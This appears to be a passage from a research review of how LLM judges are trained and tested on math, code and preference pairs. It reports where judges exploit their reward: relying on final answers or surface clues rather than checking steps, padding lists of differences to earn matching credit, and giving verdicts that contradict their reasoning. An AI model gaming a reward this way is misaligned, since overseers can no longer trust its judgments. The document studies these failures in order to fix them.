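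In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Setting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. One solution in the pair did this, while the other halved the 4 and got (2, 2), with a sum of 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem correctly on its own, but as a judge it praised the steps that led to (2, 2) and objected to (8, 2).

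Lucky guesses probably inflate the gap on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows the answer to 20% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 40% right, half of them by luck. If it also guesses when judging the questions it got right by luck, its measured gap is 25%, even though it uses everything it knows.

#### A reward for the judge's own solution

S2J addresses the gap by making the judge solve the problem before it compares the two solutions. Half of the reward depends on the judge's own answer:

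reward = 0.5 × (verdict is right) + 0.5 × (own answer is right)

A rule-based matcher checks the judge's own answer. Human preference pairs have no reference answer, so a separate score-only model rates the judge's own response and the two candidates. The judge gets the second half of the reward if its response scores closer to the preferred candidate than to the other. If the scoring model ranks the two candidates in the wrong order, only the verdict counts.

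Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each half of the reward and with both. The gap in this table is an average over the MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA parts of PPE:

| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE human preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Own answer only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

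The gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, a reduction of 16.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives the 16.2 as a percentage rather than percentage points. Training on verdicts alone reduced the gap by 6.9 points, or 18%.

This is the most direct evidence here about judges trained partly on answer-checked pairs. After training on verdicts alone, the judge was still wrong on three in ten problems it could solve. Other judges trained only on verdicts show similar results. RRM-7B reduced its starting model's gap from 30.2% to 25.6%, and a version of RM-R1 built on the same model reduced it to 23.6%.

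Rewarding only the judge's own answer made its verdicts worse, so a judge can evidently learn to write out a solution and then ignore it. With rewards for both the answer and the verdict, the gap on MATH fell from 33.7% to 12.1%. On GPQA, where the model can solve fewer problems and luck matters more, the gap fell only from 44.5% to 32.5%.

S2J therefore makes a judge better at comparing answers, but it is less clear whether it also makes the judge better at checking steps. In the example with f(8), the trained judge first found the answer 10 and then correctly identified the step where the other solution went wrong. An error is presumably easier to find once it is clear that the solution must contain one, but this is only one example.

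Judges can also learn to solve a problem before judging the responses without a special reward for doing so. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1, which was rewarded only for its verdicts, learned to write its own reference answers and compare the responses with them. This fits the result that DirectJudge, which writes no reasoning, fell furthest behind on math and code.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately avoided having the judge write a reference answer when they built FARE. They argue that a wrong reference can badly mislead the judge, and that solving a problem is harder than evaluating a solution to it. The study by Zhou and colleagues supports the first point, since models that solved hard problems incorrectly often then rejected correct solutions. Solving first therefore helps most on problems the judge can reliably solve, though the judge needs the least help with those.

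### Errors that leave the final answer unchanged

Ordinary answer-matched pairs cannot show whether a judge compares answers or checks steps, because both methods favor the same solution. A test has to change the steps and the answer separately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* applies such a test to a measure of reasoning ability. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts has the right answer, while CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge to approve that attempt's reasoning.

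The audit began with 720 correct solutions that two Qwen3.5 models wrote for competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four edited versions of each. Three models then judged every version three times, and the table shows how often approvals outnumbered rejections. V4-Flash is a large DeepSeek model, and R1-distill is the 8-billion-parameter model that CoT-Pass@k normally uses.

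| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed midway, answer still right | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

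Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any of the three. Changing only the final answer cut V4-Flash's approvals by 75 points and Qwen3.6's by 64. Both models approved solutions more often again when the same wrong value also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning, although that damages more of the solution. Their approvals seem to have depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

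V4-Flash must do more than that, since it still rejected three quarters of the consistently wrong solutions. It may have solved the problem itself, or detected arithmetic that no longer added up around the changed value. The size of the change also mattered in this version. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the right value, but only 26% of those more than double it.

Changing numbers midway through a solution gives only limited evidence of whether judges check the reasoning, because a program picked the numbers at random and nobody checked whether later steps depended on them. Most of the solutions were also very long, with a median of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, so a judge might reasonably treat one wrong digit as a slip. This objection doesn't apply to the solutions with a consistent wrong answer, because their conclusion is false.

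All three judges were general models that had not been trained on preference pairs, so the audit shows how judges may behave before such training. It also shows why agreement between judges is poor evidence that they check reasoning, since two judges that both rely on the final answer will agree. The audit cites a study in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning.

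#### Noticing an error and finding it

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested judges on errors that were easier to see. They took 450 math solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, typically by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule.

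GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then judged the solutions. All three are general models, not judges trained on checkable pairs. In the first task, each model received one step along with everything before it. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to locate the error.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: flagged when wrong | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
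| One step: flagged when correct | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: flagged when flawed | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: flagged when flawless | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The models flagged about nine in ten flawed solutions, but also roughly half of the flawless ones. They also often pointed to the wrong step. The best model, o4-mini, identified the exact step in 68.0% of the flawed solutions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 55.8%.

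These rates also indicate how well a judge would do on pairs. If it flags a share d of flawed solutions and a share f of flawless ones, and prefers the unflagged solution, the formula for surface clues gives

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (d − f)

For whole solutions in C²-Faith, that gives 67% for GPT-4.1, 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 77% for o4-mini. For numbers changed midway through a solution in the CoT-Pass@k audit, it gives about 50% for all three judges. When only the final answer changed, V4-Flash would reach 87%.

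Differences in how suspicious the judges were therefore don't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The errors in Mittal and Arike's study were also easier to detect, probably because the solutions were much shorter and each edit broke an actual inference. General models can check steps to some extent, but much less reliably than they notice a wrong final answer.

They are even worse at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the models still rated its completeness about 3 out of 4 on average.

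### Stricter judges and wrong reasons

A judge can also reject a wrong solution because of an error that is not there. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 200 problems each from AIME and GPQA, then check its own answers. A stronger model judged that only 25.6% of the rejections on AIME and 25.3% on GPQA identified the actual error.

The paper describes this measure in one place as a share of correct rejections, but in another it seems to cover all rejections, including those of correct answers. If it covers all rejections, some of the invalid ones were simply wrong verdicts. GPT-4o-mini is also an old general model, and it was checking its own work, so it was likely to repeat its mistakes. A judge trained to compare other models' solutions might do considerably better.

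In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote false scientific claims in which the most prominent part was true and the error lay in how several pieces of evidence fit together. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of these. A math solution with a right answer and a wrong step is similar, because the part that is easiest to check is correct.

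Gemini rejected more false claims when instructed to check every part of a claim, but it also rejected more true ones. Training Qwen3-8B on these claims, both with example judgments and with reinforcement learning, also made it more inclined to reject claims in general, but did not improve its reasoning about them.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found something similar in mathematics. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 proofs that people had labeled correct or incorrect. The model judged one proof at a time and received a reward when its verdict matched the label.

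They then tested it on new proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%.

| Judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
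| Untrained, stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained, standard prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs. But on the numerical problems, the trained judge accepted only a quarter as many correct solutions as before, and the solutions it accepted were hardly more likely to be correct. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which would justify lower recall. But if the judge had learned to recognize mathematical errors, precision on these problems should have risen more.

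Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold. A stricter prompt had nearly the same effect without any training, which supports this (second row of the table). The training collection also contained surface clues. On its test portion, a rule based on whether the problem mentioned a triangle and whether the proof contained a row of three hyphens was right 65% of the time, better than GPT-4.1.

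These proofs had human labels, and the judge received them one at a time. Becoming stricter doesn't help a judge that compares two solutions, because it still has to choose one. Training on pairs may therefore avoid this failure, although the choice can still depend on style.

### Judges that locate the faulty step

Some trained judges do find wrong steps. On ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step in a math solution or report that there is none. Xu and colleagues compared FARE-8B with other models that write out their reasoning:

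| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMATH | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 68.5 | 67.7 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| StepWiser-7B | 72.4 | 68.3 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |

FARE-8B beat two general models about nine times its size and did especially well on the two sets of olympiad problems. The larger FARE-20B almost matched GPT-5. FARE's training data also included solutions with labels for individual steps, all in math, so neither result shows that a judge learns to check steps from pairs labeled by final answer.

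FARE shows that a fairly small model can learn to check steps when its training labels require it. Models that output only a score for each step do even better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM scored 73.5, ten points more than FARE-8B. Kamoi and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues also improved models' ability to find errors by training them on step labels.

There is less evidence that judges trained only on verdicts check the reasoning. Training raises their accuracy, J1 writes its own answers, and S2J's verdict-only version becomes somewhat better at judging solutions to problems it can solve. None of these studies tested such a judge on solutions with planted errors that left the final answer unchanged. That test would take little work, because a program can plant the errors and the judges already exist.

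### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If a judge can get the verdict reward without good reasons, one remedy is to reward the reasons directly. This requires trusted reasons for each pair and a way to compare the judge's reasons with them.

#### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used the reasons that people had written for their choices in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones. The judge also lists its reasons, and another language model matches the two lists. Each point can have only one partner, so a judge can't cover several human reasons with one broad statement. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

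rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human reasons)

The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. In one pair, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models picked the right response, but o3 noted that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winner for its use of emoji and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit.

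For training, Wang and colleagues replaced this average with a measure that also rewards putting the important reasons first:

reasons score = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons)

The precision at a position is the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. Suppose there are two human reasons and the judge lists three. If its first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If its second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58. The full reward is a product:

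reward = verdict reward × reasons score

A judgment with the wrong verdict receives no reward, however good its reasons are. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges with this reward and with the verdict reward alone:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
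| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, the judge trained on verdicts alone and the judge trained on verdicts and reasons named the right response about equally often, so the difference between them did not show up in the verdict reward. Before training, 17.8% of the stated reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 62.0%, while training on verdicts and reasons reduced it almost to zero. The judge trained on verdicts alone also relied more on style and made more claims that nobody could check.

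These were human preference pairs, mostly without a checkable answer. A judge trained on math pairs might keep doing calculations because they help it find the right verdict. On RM-Bench's math questions, the 30B judge scored 95.9% with the verdict reward and 95.5% with the combined one, so rewarding reasons didn't help there. On code, the score rose from 81.3% to 84.4% with the combined reward.

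#### Difference alignment

*RightDiff* applies the same idea to a mixture that also includes math and code pairs. Its judge lists the differences between the two responses, identifies which ones matter, and turns those into criteria. It then compares the responses on each criterion before giving a verdict.

The trusted reasons come from the team's large teacher model, which follows the same steps. When the teacher writes the criteria, it sees the list of differences but not the responses, which makes it harder to invent criteria that suit a favorite. The team also checks that the teacher's quotations actually appear in the responses. If the reference list has K items, then

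alignment = (total match score in the best one-to-one matching) / K

reward = verdict reward × alignment

Suppose the reference list for Nora's pair has two items: B adds where it should multiply, and its total is therefore wrong. A judgment that picks A, points out the addition and calls A tidier matches one of the two items and earns 0.5. A judgment that picks A only for its tidiness earns 0, whereas the ordinary verdict reward would give it 1. Alignment scores can also differ between judgments of the same pair when all their verdicts are right, so GRPO gets a signal from more pairs.

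If the reference list has n items, only the judge's first n claims count. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, apparently because a longer list was more likely to include the right ones. Adding the two rewards also worked less well than multiplying them, because a judge could then earn credit for sensible comments that led to the wrong verdict.

#### A separate judge for each criterion

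Chen and colleagues check the reasons in a different way. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria and says which response is better on each. A second model, which they call a probe, answers the same question for one criterion at a time. It doesn't see the judge's other answers or its final verdict, so the judge can't earn this reward simply by declaring its favorite better on every criterion. The reward is a weighted sum:

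reward = verdict reward + share of criteria on which judge and probe agree + 0.2 × format reward

The judge also learns to write better criteria from reference lists that it sees only during training. STEP-GRM uses the same four sources of pairs as *RightDiff*, including math and code. It does well with a reward that is added rather than multiplied, so multiplying is apparently not essential when an independent model checks each judgment.

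All three teams measured the quality of reasons before reinforcement learning, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on verdicts and reasons:

| Measure | Before | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| RightDiff: right verdicts without matching evidence (lower is better) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 5.1% |
| STEP-GRM: correct judgments on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

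In each case, training only on verdicts made the reasons worse, but not the verdicts on the teams' ordinary tests. STEP-GRM's verdict-only version, for example, improved from 72.8% to 74.9% on HelpSteer3. But on the harder RM-Bench, where bad responses can have a more impressive style, RightDiff's verdict-only version fell from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the version trained on reasons rose to 76.1%. This suggests the verdict-only judge had come to rely more on surface clues.

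The last column of the table looks better than it should, because each judge trained on something very close to the measure in its row. Wang and colleagues also tested rationale consistency on creative writing, using reasons from different annotators. Verdict-only training lowered the score from 23.9% to 16.8%, and the combined reward raised it only to 25.3%, so in this new area the reward mostly prevented the decline. The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are better evidence that rewarding reasons helps, because neither benchmark grades the reasons.

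#### Where trusted reasons could come from

The main objection to all three methods is that they need someone to supply correct reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs careful human explanations, which limits how far it can scale. Human explanations are also incomplete, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that no annotator mentioned.

A teacher model is cheaper, but its reasons may be wrong. *RightDiff* keeps a teacher's explanation when its verdict matches the label, so bad reasons can pass, just as a judge can earn the verdict reward for bad reasons. Hiding the responses during one step and checking the quotations help, but neither proves that the stated difference is the one that matters. STEP-GRM has a similar weakness because its probe was trained on a teacher's judgments. Rewarding agreement with a teacher also discourages a judge from reporting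 errors that the teacher overlooks.

Math and code make it possible to avoid some of these problems. If a team makes the wrong solution by editing one line, it knows where the error is, and a program can check whether the judge names that line. If a program fails a unit test, the team could ask the judge for an input that exposes the bug. For `warmest`, the judge could give a list of temperatures below zero, and running both programs on it would confirm the judge's reason without a human or teacher. None of the three teams tried rewarding the judge for either kind of answer.
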